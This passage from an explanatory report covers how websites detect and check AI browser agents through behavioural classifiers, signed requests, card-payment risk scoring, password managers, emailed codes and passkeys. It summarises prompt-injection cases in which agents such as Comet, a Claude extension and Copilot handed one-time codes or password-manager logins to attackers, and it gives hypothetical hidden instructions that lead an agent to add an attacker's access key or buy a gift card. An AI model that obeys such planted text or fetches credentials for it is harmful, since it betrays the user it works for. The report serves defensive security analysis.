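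Their typing also differed. Atlas, ChatGPT's remote agent and Perplexity's Comet browser pasted whole pieces of text. The Claude extension normally filled in a field without key presses, and when the researchers told it to type, it left less than a millisecond between keys. Manus left 1.4 milliseconds and Skyvern about 9.5. The students typed far more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

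The researchers trained a classifier to recognize each agent and the humans. Its F1 score, which would be 1 if it put every visit in the right group, was 0.82 with the browser features alone and 0.9994 with typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour.

That result came from the same three tasks used to train the classifier. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Some of this drop may come from the classifier mistaking one agent for another, which matters less to a site that only needs to distinguish people from agents. Adding the browser features brought the score back above 0.93. But the students all used their own computers, so no student had the same browser features as an agent. On a real site, a user and the agent in her browser would share most of those features.

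Detection also takes time. With behaviour alone, accuracy kept improving for about three minutes, and the agents typically finished a whole task in that time. Changing an email address takes much less time, so a site might have to decide whether to ask for reauthentication while its evidence is still weak.

A site that keeps using a detector built only to distinguish humans from traditional bots can mistake AI agents for people. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a tool that lets programs operate a browser. Three of their detectors each classified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human. A fourth caught them all, apparently because Playwright happened to leave out events that the detector used to recognize people. New classifiers with a separate category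 for agents caught every agent session.

The researchers then tried to disguise the agent by replaying real people's cursor movements, but the classifiers still detected it. Playwright, the automation tool, doesn't produce the stream of small pointer and wheel signals that a physical mouse does, and replaying the movements didn't add them. So the classifiers were detecting Playwright. An agent that controlled the mouse through the operating system might produce those signals, but the researchers didn't test one.

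The perfect result may also be partly due to differences in the tasks. The human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agent was filling in forms, reading pages and logging in.

False alarms could also be a problem. When Choudhary and colleagues' classifier used only two features, 99.4% of the sessions it labelled as agents were agents, but agents made up a third of the test data. If agents made up 1% of a site's sessions and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, only about 77% of the sessions it flagged would be agents. The rest would mostly be people who got an unnecessary prompt, perhaps including some who use a keyboard or assistive software instead of a mouse.

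Even with perfect detection, a site couldn't tell whether the user wanted the action, because an agent that has followed a hidden instruction moves the mouse the same way as one doing its job. The site could treat the presence of an agent as a risk and require more proof before gated actions. But that would interrupt obedient agents as often as misled ones, and give agents' makers a reason to imitate people more closely. Wang and colleagues found no sign that the seven agents were trying to avoid detection, but they expect an arms race.

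### Agents that identify themselves

Agents could also identify themselves. Under Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, an agent cryptographically signs its requests, and the site checks the signature against a key that the agent's maker has published. A thief can copy a browser's user agent string but can't forge this signature without the private key.

The scheme is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that don't take part. They also turned on the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, and sent all seven agents to their test site. Cloudflare stopped only Manus, which appears in its directory of verified bots. The other six finished their tasks. The researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid products, which may do better.

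In this test, the only agent blocked was the one that was easiest to identify. If sites mainly use declarations to keep agents out, agent makers have little reason to provide them. A site could instead give declared agents a reduced set of actions, such as letting them read orders but not change the delivery address. The signature would then help create something like a separate privilege tier, although an agent in the user's browser could avoid it by not signing.

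### Card payments under 3-D Secure 2

Online card payments have the most developed system of risk scores, and the cardholder's bank does the scoring. 3-D Secure 2 is the protocol through which a shop asks that bank, known as the issuer, to check a buyer. It works as follows:

1. The buyer chooses to pay, and the shop's payment software sends an authentication request to a server run by the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard.
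2. The network's server finds the issuer from the card number and passes the request on.
3. The issuer computes a score and replies. In the frictionless outcome, it accepts the buyer without asking for anything. Otherwise it can demand a challenge or refuse.
4. If there is a challenge, the issuer shows its own page inside the shop's checkout or sends a prompt to its app. The buyer enters a code or approves the payment.
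5. The issuer reports the result to the shop through the network.
6. The shop submits the payment itself, with a code showing that the issuer authenticated the buyer.

The request can contain much more than a website normally knows at login. Besides the amount and the shop's name, it has fields for the network address, the browser's language, the screen size and the time zone. The shop can add how long the customer has had an account there, how many purchases they have made in the past six months, whether they have used the delivery address before, and how they logged in.

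The issuer combines what the shop knows about the customer with its own record of what the cardholder usually buys. This information describes the account and the device but doesn't show who placed the order.

Under the card networks' rules, the issuer usually bears fraud losses once it has authenticated the buyer, including in the frictionless case. If the shop skips authentication, the shop usually bears them. Shops therefore have a reason to send the request, and issuers have a reason to challenge buyers they doubt, even though challenges drive away some honest customers.

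### European exemptions

In the European Economic Area, the law requires strong customer authentication unless an exemption applies, so an issuer can't skip it just because a payment has a good score. The exemption for low-risk payments depends on the payment company's own fraud rate, measured as the fraudulent share of the total value of its remote card payments over a quarter.

| Fraud rate no higher than | Largest exempt card payment |
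|---|---|
| 0.13% | €100 |
| 0.06% | €250 |
| 0.01% | €500 |

Either the issuer or the shop's payment company can apply this exemption, based on its own fraud rate. If the payment company applies it, the shop's side usually bears any fraud loss, and the issuer can still insist on authentication. Whichever company applies the exemption must also check for warning signs such as unusual spending, an unfamiliar device or an abnormal location.

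Companies that keep fraud low get higher limits. If a bank's fraud rate had fallen from 0.12% to 0.06%, as the EBA's average did, its limit would have risen from €100 to €250, and it could have stopped challenging many ordinary purchases.

A separate exemption covers remote payments of up to €30. It stops applying once the exempt payments since the last strong authentication exceed €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank uses. The low-risk exemption has no such cumulative limit.

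### One purchase by an agent

Suppose a user in France asks an agent in her own browser to reorder an €80 printer cartridge from a shop that has stored her card. Her bank's fraud rate is 0.05%, so it can exempt low-risk payments up to €250.

The agent opens the shop's site, which recognizes the user's cookie, and clicks through to the order. The shop sends the bank an authentication request with her usual network address and browser, a three-year-old account and a delivery address she has used many times. The bank finds nothing unusual and accepts the payment without a challenge. The user learns of the payment from the shop's email or her bank statement.

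If the agent misreads the page and orders eight cartridges, the total is €640. No low-risk exemption covers that amount, so the bank asks her to approve the payment on her phone, where she can see the amount and refuse. If the agent orders two cartridges instead of one, the total is €160 and the bank probably doesn't ask for her approval.

A hidden instruction might instead lead the agent to buy an €80 gift card and have it emailed to a stranger. The 3-D Secure message has fields for gift cards and email delivery, so the bank may find the purchase suspicious if the shop fills them in. If the instruction only makes the agent swap the cartridge for a similarly priced product sent to the usual address, the bank has very little evidence that anything is wrong.

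The low score could also make it harder for the user to dispute the purchase later. If she tells her bank that she didn't make it, the bank's records show her usual computer, her usual address and a shop she uses regularly. Whether the payment was unauthorized may depend on what she allowed the agent to do, which those records don't contain.

In a remote browser, the same order would come from an unfamiliar network and device, so the bank would be more likely to send a challenge, even for €80. The agent would then have to wait for the user unless it could get the code itself. The agent on her own computer can do more harm in this case because the bank has more reason to trust it.

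Outside Europe, the agent may face even fewer checks. The United States has no general requirement for strong authentication of card payments, and many shops there charge a stored card without using 3-D Secure.

### The card networks' agent programmes

Mastercard and Visa have started to treat AI agents as a separate kind of buyer. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce. In both, a registered agent pays with a token, a substitute for the card number that the network can restrict to that agent. The user confirms their identity when they set up the card and can limit what the agent may spend.

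In October 2025, Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, in which approved agents sign their requests to shops using the same signing standard as Web Bot Auth. A shop can check that an agent belongs to Visa's programme before deciding whether to let it browse or buy.

These tokens let an issuer see that a known agent is paying and compare the purchase with that agent's past behaviour. Without them, the issuer would either treat the agent as unknown or mistake it for the cardholder. A spending limit also applies regardless of what a web page persuades the agent to do. If the user in France had set a limit of €100, the order for two cartridges would have failed.

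The signature identifies the agent but doesn't show that the agent is doing what the user asked. If a registered agent follows a hidden instruction, it still signs the request, and a purchase within the limit goes through. A signed mandate, which records what the user approved, is meant to address this.

The programmes also cover only purchases made through them. The agent that reordered the cartridge used a session that was already open and a card number stored at the shop, so it didn't need an agent token. The shop and the bank both processed the order as the user's own.

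## Passwords and codes an agent can reach

Most risk scores do not distinguish an agent in the user's own browser from the user, so a site that wants to stop the agent usually needs a checkpoint. Most checkpoints ask for a secret, such as a password or a one-time code. These checkpoints stop an agent only if the agent cannot reach the secret or declines to use it. An agent can reach a secret if, without the user's help, it can read the secret or operate whatever supplies it.

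An agent can therefore submit a password without knowing it. If the browser has filled in the field, the agent only has to press the button.

Many checkpoints accept more than one kind of proof. The agent needs only the easiest one to reach when any one is enough, as in GitHub's sudo mode. If a site requires a password and then a code, the agent needs both, so the checkpoint is as strong as the harder one to reach.

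### Six secrets and three positions

*Simple But Not Secure* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists authenticator apps, text messages, phone calls, hardware tokens and email as the ways people get one-time codes. The table shows which common secrets an agent can reach from each of the three positions described earlier, assuming it would use them.

| Secret | Agent in the user's browser | Agent in a remote browser | Agent controlling the desktop |
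|---|---|---|---|
| Password that a browser or password manager fills in | Yes, if the manager is unlocked and doesn't ask first | No, unless the manager also serves that browser | Yes, if the manager is unlocked and doesn't ask first |
| Password the user gave the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code sent to webmail | Yes, if the mailbox is logged in | Only if the user logged in to the mailbox there | Yes, if the mailbox is logged in |
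| Text message that also appears on the computer | Only if it appears on a web page | No | Yes |
| Code generated by a password manager | Yes, if the manager fills in codes without asking | No, unless the manager also serves that browser | Yes, if the manager is unlocked |
| Code shown only on a separate phone | No | No | No |

A password that the user types into the chat is the easiest credential for an agent to reach. Unlike a one-time code, it still works after its first use, so the agent can use it again at the next reauthentication prompt.

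A code from a password manager may satisfy a site that requires two factors, but it adds little protection against an agent if the same unlocked program also holds the password, because the agent then needs to reach only that program.

The code on a separate phone is the only secret in the table that an agent can't reach from any of the three positions. The agent has to wait for the user to read the code and type it in. The user can still pass the checkpoint for an agent that has gone wrong, because she can't see from a six-digit code what the agent is about to do.

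### Agents that decline

The second half of the condition depends on the agent's maker, not the site. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven AI browsers and extensions on a Mac in January and February 2026. When asked, Perplexity's Comet typed text into ordinary fields but not password fields. Anthropic's Claude extension and OpenAI's Atlas in agent mode typed into both.

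Those two agents could also read what a user had typed into a password field, even though the screen showed only dots. The text behind the dots is part of the page's data, and the Claude extension reported that it had read the page's structure directly. Password managers fill in the same kind of field, so an agent may be able to read those passwords too.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution that their tests often couldn't distinguish an agent that was unable to do something from one whose model refused. A refusal is the weaker protection, because a differently worded instruction may get around it. A site can't check which kind it is dealing with or rely on the next version to refuse as well.

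### Codes sent to the account's own email

Suppose a shop emails a code to the customer's existing address before it lets anyone change that address. This is a sensible defence against a thief who has stolen only the customer's cookie for the shop, because the thief can open the settings page but not the mailbox. A thief who copied every cookie in the browser might get into both, but many thefts are narrower.

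An agent in the user's browser normally has access to both the shop and mailbox sessions. It can request a code from the shop, open the mailbox in another tab and copy the code. A user who asked for the address change may be glad that the agent can finish it alone, but an agent that misread the task can also use the code to change the address.

One way to measure how strong a correct code is as evidence is to divide the probability that the account's owner can supply it by the probability that an unwanted actor can. Suppose nearly all owners can open their mailboxes, but only one in 50 cookie thieves can. The ratio is about 50, so a correct code is strong evidence for the owner. If the unwanted actor is a misled agent that also has access to the mailbox, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is the ratio. A correct code then gives the shop almost no evidence about whether the user wanted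 the change.

The emailed code still stops someone who has stolen a session cookie, so the shop has no reason to drop it. But the code only works if whoever controls the web session can't also read the user's mailbox, and many users have given their agent access to both.

Password resets have the same weakness. *Agentic Email*, an article on software developer Martin Fowler's website, warns that an attacker could ask an agent that manages a mailbox to forward the reset messages and delete them. It describes one person's precaution of giving the agent read-only access to email and no internet connection. That agent can still read a code but can't enter it on a website or send it to anyone. A user could get part of the same protection by having an agent do account work in a remote browser that isn't logged in to the mailbox.

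### Codes and links before agents

Before browser agents, research on emailed codes mostly concerned speed and convenience. *Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods* (Wiefling, Patil and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of email: one with a six-digit code in the body, one with the code in both the subject line and the body, and one with a link.

The researchers recruited 592 people through the crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk between July and October 2019 and kept 451 for the analysis. Each participant created an account on a test website, logged in with the new password, and then had to pass one of the three email checks. Afterwards, participants listed three feelings they had when asked to verify their identity.

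The whole check took a median of 34 seconds. Entering the code or opening the link took only three to six seconds of that, and the researchers concluded that delivering and opening the email mattered most. Among people who did everything on a desktop, 88% of those with a code copied and pasted it, and they completed this step faster than people with a link, who had to confirm their device on an extra page. When participants read the email on a phone and logged in on a desktop, the link was faster than a code in the email body because they had to type the code.

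About 15% of participants who received a link listed feeling anxious, compared with about 7% in each of the code groups. Wiefling and colleagues suggested that people had learned not to open links in emails. No participant tried more than one method, so these are first reactions and not preferences. The researchers recommended considering a code in the subject line. On desktops, this was faster overall than a link, but not significantly faster than a code in the body.

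They assumed that the attacker couldn't get into the victim's mailbox. On that assumption, the link was the safest of the three, because a fake website can trick a user into typing a code but can't easily take over a link that opens the real site. But an agent with access to the mailbox can open the link as easily as it can copy the code. A code in the subject line is slightly easier to get, because it appears in the message list before the agent opens anything.

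If the desktop browser is logged in to the user's mailbox, an agent in that browser can read an emailed code even when the user opens the email on a phone. To keep the code from the agent, the site has to send it somewhere the browser can't open.

### Agents that read codes for attackers

Security researchers have published at least three cases in which an AI product retrieved a code from a user's mail for an attacker.

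*Agentic Browser Security*, which Chaikin and Sahib published in August 2025, describes a case in which Comet read a one-time code in the user's Gmail account. This appears to be the case that Hossen cites. Perplexity released a first fix two days after receiving the report, but it was incomplete. A later fix seemed to work, but tests after publication showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully solved the problem. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

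The security company Zenity found that a misled Claude extension could relay verification codes from Gmail, which let an attacker take over accounts at Slack and X. According to SecurityWeek, Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025.

In a 2026 test by the security company ERNW, a malicious page opened through Firefox's AI feature got Microsoft's Copilot to send out a verification code from the subject line of an email in the user's connected inbox. PrivacySavvy's *Mozilla Fixes Firefox AI Flaw that could Leak Email Verification Codes* reports that Mozilla fixed the flaw.

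Copilot reached that mailbox through a permission the user had given the AI service, not through a browser tab. Logging out of webmail before starting an agent may therefore not keep the agent out of the mailbox if its maker also has a connection to the account.

All three are demonstrations, so they show that these products could retrieve codes but not how often attackers succeed against real users. The makers' fixes mostly aim to stop the agent from following hostile instructions. The agent can still read the mailbox, so it can fetch a code if it misunderstands its task.

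### An unlocked password manager

Password managers were built to make passwords easy to use in the browser, which also helps an agent. In *PerplexedBrowser*, Zenity Labs found that a hostile calendar invitation could lead Comet to give an attacker logins from an unlocked 1Password account, and even to change that account's password. The change required the current password, but the 1Password browser extension supplied it. Zenity Labs sent the report to the makers of Comet and 1Password in November 2025.

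In the configuration Zenity tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. This is much like an elevated window, except that it covers every site with a saved login. A second factor on the 1Password account would have kept the attacker from logging in with the new password, but the agent could still have read the stored entries.

1Password responded by adding two settings that users have to turn on. One turns off automatic login to its web app, and the other makes the extension ask the user, in a pop-up the agent can't see, before it fills anything in. Zenity Labs says the two together would have prevented the attack. Perplexity improved its detection of such attacks, made Comet ask for confirmation more often, and let companies block the agent from chosen sites.

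Some browsers now use saved passwords to carry out gated actions themselves. When Chrome finds that a saved password has leaked, it can offer to replace the password. On supported sites, it generates a new one and makes the change. Google's *Automated password change* describes this as a generative AI feature for adults in the United States. The user accepts the offer, but if a site asks for the current password, the password manager supplies it.

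### Filling in a password without revealing it

Password managers have also introduced features made for agents. Most combine two protections: they hide the secret from the AI model, and they ask a person before releasing it. 1Password for Claude, which launched on July 16, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), does both. In the documentation from 1Password and in Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, a login works as follows:

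1. Claude reaches a login page and asks 1Password for a login, sometimes with a short reason.
2. The 1Password desktop app shows the user which login Claude wants. She can approve it, choose another or refuse, and she confirms her choice with biometrics, such as a fingerprint.
3. Claude stops reading the page.
4. The 1Password extension fills in the login, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it failed, the extension clears the fields.
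5. Claude starts reading again. It learns which login it used and whether the attempt succeeded, but not the password.

The third step deals with the problem Roesner and Kohlbrenner found, since the agent isn't looking while the password is in the field. The extension also hides its menus in any tab the agent controls, so the agent can't click a suggested login. It fills in a login only on pages that match the login's saved web address, which protects against fake sites.

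The feature covers passwords and one-time codes stored in 1Password, but not yet passkeys. For agents in remote browsers, 1Password has a similar arrangement with Browserbase, which runs such browsers. Browserbase's *Secure credentials for AI agents* describes asking the user for approval on their phone or computer and filling in passwords and codes automatically.

With these features, the agent can't use the password without the person's help, so the password is no longer within its reach in the sense used here. The protection is weaker on a desktop where an agent can run programs. 1Password accepts that an attacker who can run code under the user's account could interfere with the process.

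Gemini, the agent in Google's Chrome, can log in through Google Password Manager without receiving the password. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user must give permission first, but Chrome then keeps a list of sites where Gemini may log in automatically until the user removes them. Permission given for one task may therefore still apply weeks later. When Gemini works in a remote browser, it stops at a login page and waits for the user.

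In March 2026, Bitwarden, another password manager, announced a developer toolkit called the Agent Access SDK. The user must approve each request for a credential on her own device, and Bitwarden then releases only that credential, not the whole vault. Unlike 1Password's extension, which fills in the page, the toolkit gives the credential to the agent's software, so the developer of that software has to keep it away from the model.

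### After the password is accepted

Nancy Wang, 1Password's chief technology officer, said the aim was to let an agent use a credential without seeing it. But an agent that never sees the password still gets whatever access the site grants after accepting it at a checkpoint.

Suppose the agent in the GitHub example reaches the sudo prompt and the developer approves the login with her fingerprint. The password manager fills in the password, and GitHub opens the elevated window in the session the agent is using, just as if she had typed the password herself.

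1Password lists the agent's behaviour once a session exists as a risk it accepts, and relies on the agent's maker for safeguards.

Hiding the password is still worthwhile because an attacker who steers the agent can't copy it, try it on other sites or use it to log in later. When the elevated window closes, the agent can't reopen it on its own. But an access token that the agent created during the window would still work.

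The approval prompt doesn't narrow the window either. It identifies the login and may include the agent's reason, which 1Password treats as unverified.

If a site asked for the password at every gated action, the developer could approve or refuse each one only if her password manager also asked her before each use. 1Password's documentation is unclear about whether it would do so within a single task. It says the next request will trigger a new prompt, but also that an approved login stays available to the agent's session until that session ends, with a limit of nine hours. If the agent can reuse the login during that time, the fingerprint the developer gave in the morning to let it log in to GitHub could also let it pass a password check in the afternoon.

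## Passkeys as proof that a person is present

Passwords and emailed codes are text, so an agent can often find and submit them without the user's help. A passkey is a pair of keys, and the site never receives the private one. At login, the device or program that holds the private key signs a random value from the site, normally after asking the user for a touch, a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. An agent that can't supply any of these has to wait for a person.

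A passkey prompt can give a site good evidence that somebody was at the device, but it gives much weaker evidence that the person wanted the action the site is about to carry out.

### A passkey login step by step

Sites use passkeys through WebAuthn, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The current version, Level 3 (W3C's *Web Authentication*, 2026), became an official recommendation on August 25, 2026. Level 1 dates from March 2019 and Level 2 from April 2021, according to PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. New features will go into Level 4.

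In WebAuthn, an authenticator is the device or program that holds the passkey, such as a USB security key, a phone, a laptop's security chip or a password manager. When a user registers a passkey, the authenticator creates the two keys and the site stores the public one. A later login, or a reauthentication at a checkpoint, works as follows:

1. The server generates a random challenge, and the site's page passes it to the browser.
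2. The browser writes a short record called the client data. It contains the challenge, the type of operation and the site's origin, which is the part of the web address that identifies the site. The browser fills in the origin itself, so a fake site can't claim to be the real one.
3. The browser finds an authenticator with a passkey for the site and sends it a hash of the client data, a fixed-length value that changes if anything in the record changes.
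4. The user sees which site is asking and which accounts are available, then gives the touch, PIN, fingerprint or face scan.
5. The authenticator signs the hash together with some data of its own, including two flags that record which checks it made in step 4.
6. The server verifies the signature with the stored public key and compares the challenge, origin and flags with what it expected.

Each login has a new challenge (32 bytes long in W3C's examples), so a recorded signature is useless later. An agent can click the button that starts the login, but WebAuthn always requires user interaction before an existing passkey signs anything.

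### User presence and user verification

The two flags are single bits in the signed data. The user-presence flag is 1 if somebody interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it. This test can't include a PIN or biometric recognition, so anyone with access to the authenticator can pass it.

The user-verification flag is 1 if the authenticator also checked, on the device, that an authorized user was there, for example with a PIN, a password or a fingerprint. The site learns the result but doesn't receive the PIN or fingerprint.

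Verification doesn't identify a particular person. According to W3C, two verified logins with the same passkey indicate the same user, but several people may count as that user if they know the PIN or have enrolled their fingerprints. By that definition, an agent that enters the right PIN is also the same user.

User verification is a stronger check than user presence against a colleague who finds a security key plugged into an unattended computer, because the colleague can touch the key but may not know its PIN. User presence can be the stronger check against an agent, which may have the PIN but can't touch the key.

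### What a site must request and check

A site chooses one of three settings for user verification.

| Setting | If the authenticator can verify the user | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Required | It verifies the user | The login fails |
| Preferred | It verifies the user | The login continues with the verification flag at 0 |
| Discouraged | It normally checks only for presence | The login continues with the verification flag at 0 |

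The setting defaults to "preferred" if a developer leaves it out. Suppose a user has a passkey on her laptop and an old security key that doesn't support a PIN. With "preferred", the site gets a verified login from the laptop but only a touch from the old key. If the server checks the signature and ignores the flags, it treats the two logins as equally strong.

To be sure of a fresh verification, a site has to do four things:

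1. Generate a new challenge for this request and accept it only once.
2. Set user verification to "required".
3. Check on the server that the verification flag in the signed response is 1.
4. Reject a response that arrives too late. The page can suggest a time limit, five minutes in W3C's examples, but the browser may override it, so the server has to measure the time itself.

The third step matters because software in the browser could change "required" to "discouraged" in the request, but it can't change the flag in the response without invalidating the signature.

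If a passkey has never verified its user before, a site mustn't count the first verified response as an additional factor, because it has no reason yet to trust the authenticator's check. Otherwise, someone who found a security key without a PIN might set one and pass as a verified user. W3C recommends asking for another, equally strong factor first.

NIST's guidelines (Temoshok et al.) are more lenient. They tell sites to set user verification to "preferred" and check the flag. If the flag is 0, the passkey counts as one factor, and a site that needs two asks for another. With an agent in the browser, the other factor may be a password that the browser fills in, which leaves the touch as the only part of the login that needs a person.

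The same guidelines require users to enter the PIN or scan the fingerprint for a passkey separately from unlocking the device, so an unlocked computer shouldn't count as a fresh verification. Agencies may relax this requirement on devices they manage.

### NIST's authentication intent

A passkey prompt can supply the authentication intent that NIST requires at AAL3. The claimant, the person trying to log in, must "respond explicitly to each authentication or reauthentication request". NIST wants to make it harder for malware on the device to use an authenticator without the person knowing. The authenticator must establish the intent, so a confirmation button on the site's page isn't enough.

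Several kinds of authenticator meet the definition:

- a security key that the person must touch or reinsert for each login
- an authenticator that asks for its PIN or a fingerprint each time, including passkeys that a cloud service copies between the user's devices
- a one-time code that the person enters

Face recognition doesn't always show that a person intends to authenticate, because a phone's front camera can capture their face while they are doing something else. In that case, the phone also needs an explicit step, such as tapping a button.

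Like malware, an agent is software that can start a login on the person's device. But the definition assumes that the person is the one who responds. One-time codes nominally meet the definition, although an agent can often enter them without the person. Temoshok and colleagues also write that a login with a synced passkey "cannot proceed without the user's active participation". This is true only if software can't enter the PIN.

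Authentication intent is also limited to the wish to log in. A person can want to log in without wanting the action that the login will authorize.

### Which prompts stop an agent

A passkey prompt stops an agent if the authenticator needs something physical that the agent cannot supply. In the table, "stopped" means the agent has to wait for a person. The entries are based on how the authenticators work, not on tests with agents.

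| Passkey and check | Agent in the user's browser | Agent controlling the desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Security key with a touch | Stopped | Stopped |
| Security key with a PIN and a touch | Stopped | Stopped at the touch, even if it knows the PIN |
| Laptop with a fingerprint and no alternative | Stopped | Stopped |
| Laptop with a fingerprint or a device PIN | Normally stopped | Not stopped if it knows the PIN and can type it into the prompt |
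| Separate phone | Stopped | Stopped, unless it can operate the phone |
| Password manager that asks only for a click | Depends on where the click is | Not stopped |

An agent in the browser usually can't operate the passkey prompt because the browser or operating system draws it outside the web page. An agent that controls the desktop may be able to.

An agent in a remote browser has a different problem, because the user's laptop and security key aren't connected to the remote machine. She can use a phone's passkey on another computer by scanning a code on the screen, but the phone and the computer must be within wireless range, which NIST limits to 240 metres. Unless the remote browser's provider can forward the request, the user can't help the agent pass, even if she wants to. She would probably choose a password if the site offered one.

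Accepting a password as an alternative to the passkey, as GitHub's sudo mode does, also weakens it in the other positions, because the agent needs to pass only the easier of the two checks.

### PINs within the agent's reach

Fingerprint readers sometimes fail to recognize their owners, and some people can't use them. Temoshok and colleagues therefore require a non-biometric alternative wherever a site accepts biometrics. On a laptop, this is often the device PIN, so a prompt that appears to require a fingerprint may also accept the PIN.

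An agent is unlikely to guess the PIN. NIST allows PINs as short as four digits, but the authenticator must stop accepting attempts after at most ten consecutive failures. Ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN have a one in a thousand chance of success.

More likely, the agent already has the PIN. A user who wants an agent to work overnight might give it the PIN that unlocks the computer. That PIN may also activate her passkeys, because NIST requires users to enter a PIN separately for each but doesn't require the PINs to be different. She would then have let the agent approve passkey logins too, perhaps without realizing it.

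Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that the safety of a PIN entered through a computer depends on the computer being free of malware such as keyloggers. An agent that controls the desktop has some of the same abilities as malware, though it isn't malware itself. An operating system could refuse simulated keystrokes in its own prompt, and then knowing the PIN wouldn't help the agent.

The site can't use the verification flag to tell these cases apart, because the flag is 1 after either a PIN or a fingerprint. Temoshok and colleagues mention an extension that gives more detail about the method, but authenticators don't have to support it.

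### Software passkeys and attestation

The W3C also allows an ordinary program to act as an authenticator. It warns that when the authenticator is part of the browser, its data may be "no more trustworthy than the client data". A badly written or hostile program could set both flags to 1 without asking the user to do anything.

Such a program can't use the passkey in a user's security key, because it doesn't have the private key. Adding a new passkey is more dangerous. If a misled agent registers an attacker's software passkey while sudo mode is open, the attacker's program can from then on answer every passkey prompt on the account with both flags set to 1 and no person present. A site that relies on passkeys for its most sensitive actions should therefore ask for an existing passkey before it adds another.

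Attestation is meant to identify the kind of authenticator a user has. When the user registers a passkey, the authenticator can include a statement of its make and model, signed with a separate key. If the site's operators know that this model sets the presence flag only after a touch, they can trust the flag. Without the signed statement, the site may still receive a model number, but any program could copy that number.

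Sites rarely have this assurance for ordinary users. By default, WebAuthn requests no attestation, and the browser then removes any statement that would identify the maker. Few consumer products offer attestation anyway. Temoshok and colleagues advise public websites to accept passkeys without it, because people might otherwise fall back on text-message codes, which a fake site can steal. They recommend attestation for the federal government's own staff systems.

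An employer that issues one model of security key can therefore be fairly confident that a person touched it. An online shop can't verify the flags for a particular login, though they are probably accurate in most logins because the makers of well-known phones, laptops and password managers have no reason to falsify them.

The person who passed the check may also be someone other than the account holder. Some services let users share synced passkeys, and Temoshok and colleagues advise agencies to assume that members of the public may have shared theirs. Another flag shows whether a passkey can be synced, so a site could accept only unsyncable ones for its riskiest actions. Without attestation, though, the site can't verify that flag either.

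Level 3 also lets a site create a passkey without a visible prompt if the user has already agreed to have one. The browser can then turn off both the presence and verification checks, so a passkey's existence doesn't prove that anyone was there when the authenticator created it.

### What the signature covers

In a simple login, the authenticator signs 69 bytes: a 32-byte hash of the site's domain, one byte of flags, a four-byte counter and the 32-byte hash of the client data. None of these fields describes what the site will do after it accepts the login.

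W3C describes the signature as evidence of the user's consent to "a specific transaction", such as a login or a purchase, but the client data gives little support for this. Its standard fields record only the type, challenge and origin, and whether the request came from a page embedded in another site. It has no field for an amount, a new email address or an access key.

A careful site records on its server which action each challenge belongs to, so that a signature given for one request can't authorize another. But the person can't see that record. W3C defines user consent as agreeing to what one is being asked, which includes reading and understanding the prompt. If the prompt names only the site and the account, the person can't consent to anything more specific.

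### A touch for the wrong request

Suppose a developer uses a code-hosting site that is stricter than GitHub. It requires a passkey with user verification before every gated action and has no password fallback or elevated window. It also ends sessions after an hour of inactivity, so she is used to touching the fingerprint reader several times a day to log back in.

At 11:00, she asks an agent in her browser to find out why a webhook is failing, then takes a phone call. One of the webhook's deliveries contains an attacker's instruction to add an access key to the account. The agent opens the settings page, pastes in the attacker's key and clicks Save.

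At 11:04, the server stores the pending request and sends a challenge. A prompt naming the site and her account appears over the page. She glances at it, assumes her login has expired and touches the fingerprint reader. The server then adds the attacker's key.

Every check worked as designed. The challenge was new, the origin was correct and both flags were 1. The login even met NIST's definition of authentication intent, because she responded explicitly to the request. The next table compares what her authenticator signed with what it would have signed if she had only been logging in again.

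| | Logging in again | Adding the access key |
|---|---|---|
| Operation type | webauthn.get | webauthn.get |
| Origin | The code-hosting site | The code-hosting site |
| User presence | 1 | 1 |
| User verification | 1 | 1 |
| Challenge | One random value | Another random value |

Only the challenge differs, apart from the authenticator's counter, which may go up with each signature. The prompt doesn't show the challenge, and she couldn't make sense of it if it did.

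Her touch is weak evidence of what she wants. Suppose she approves 95% of the prompts for actions she wants and 60% of those for actions she doesn't. The likelihood ratio, used earlier for emailed codes, is then 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6, so her approval hardly changes the odds that she wanted the new key. The ratio would be 19 if she refused 19 out of 20 unwanted requests, but she would have to recognize them, and the prompts look the same. For telling her apart from a thief who has her password but not her laptop, the ratio would be very large, because the thief could almost never produce the signature.

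The checkpoint still limits the agent. If the developer had been at lunch, the request would have expired and the site wouldn't have added the key. An attacker who wanted to add ten keys would have needed ten touches from the developer, who would probably have become suspicious before the tenth. These limits depend on the site requiring a touch for each key, whereas in GitHub's sudo mode, one touch would have covered all ten.

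### The abandoned transaction text

WebAuthn Level 1 partly addressed this problem with an optional extension that let a site send a short text, such as "Add a new access key?", for the authenticator to display and include in what it signed. Later versions left the extension out, apparently because browser makers hadn't implemented it.

A trace of the idea seems to survive in Level 3. W3C still mentions "the prompt shown to the user by the authenticator" as an example of information a signature can cover, although there is no longer a standard way to record the prompt in the client data.

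The extension would have worked best on an authenticator with its own screen, such as a phone. Many security keys have no display, so the computer has to show the prompt. An agent that controls the desktop might be able to cover or move that prompt before the person reads it. Text shown on a separate phone would be harder to tamper with, and it would have given the developer a reason to refuse.

For card payments, a newer specification called Secure Payment Confirmation puts the amount and the payee into the data that the passkey signs. Ordinary passkey prompts have no equivalent for actions such as creating an access key or changing an email address.

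## Confirmation dialogs and what they show about intent

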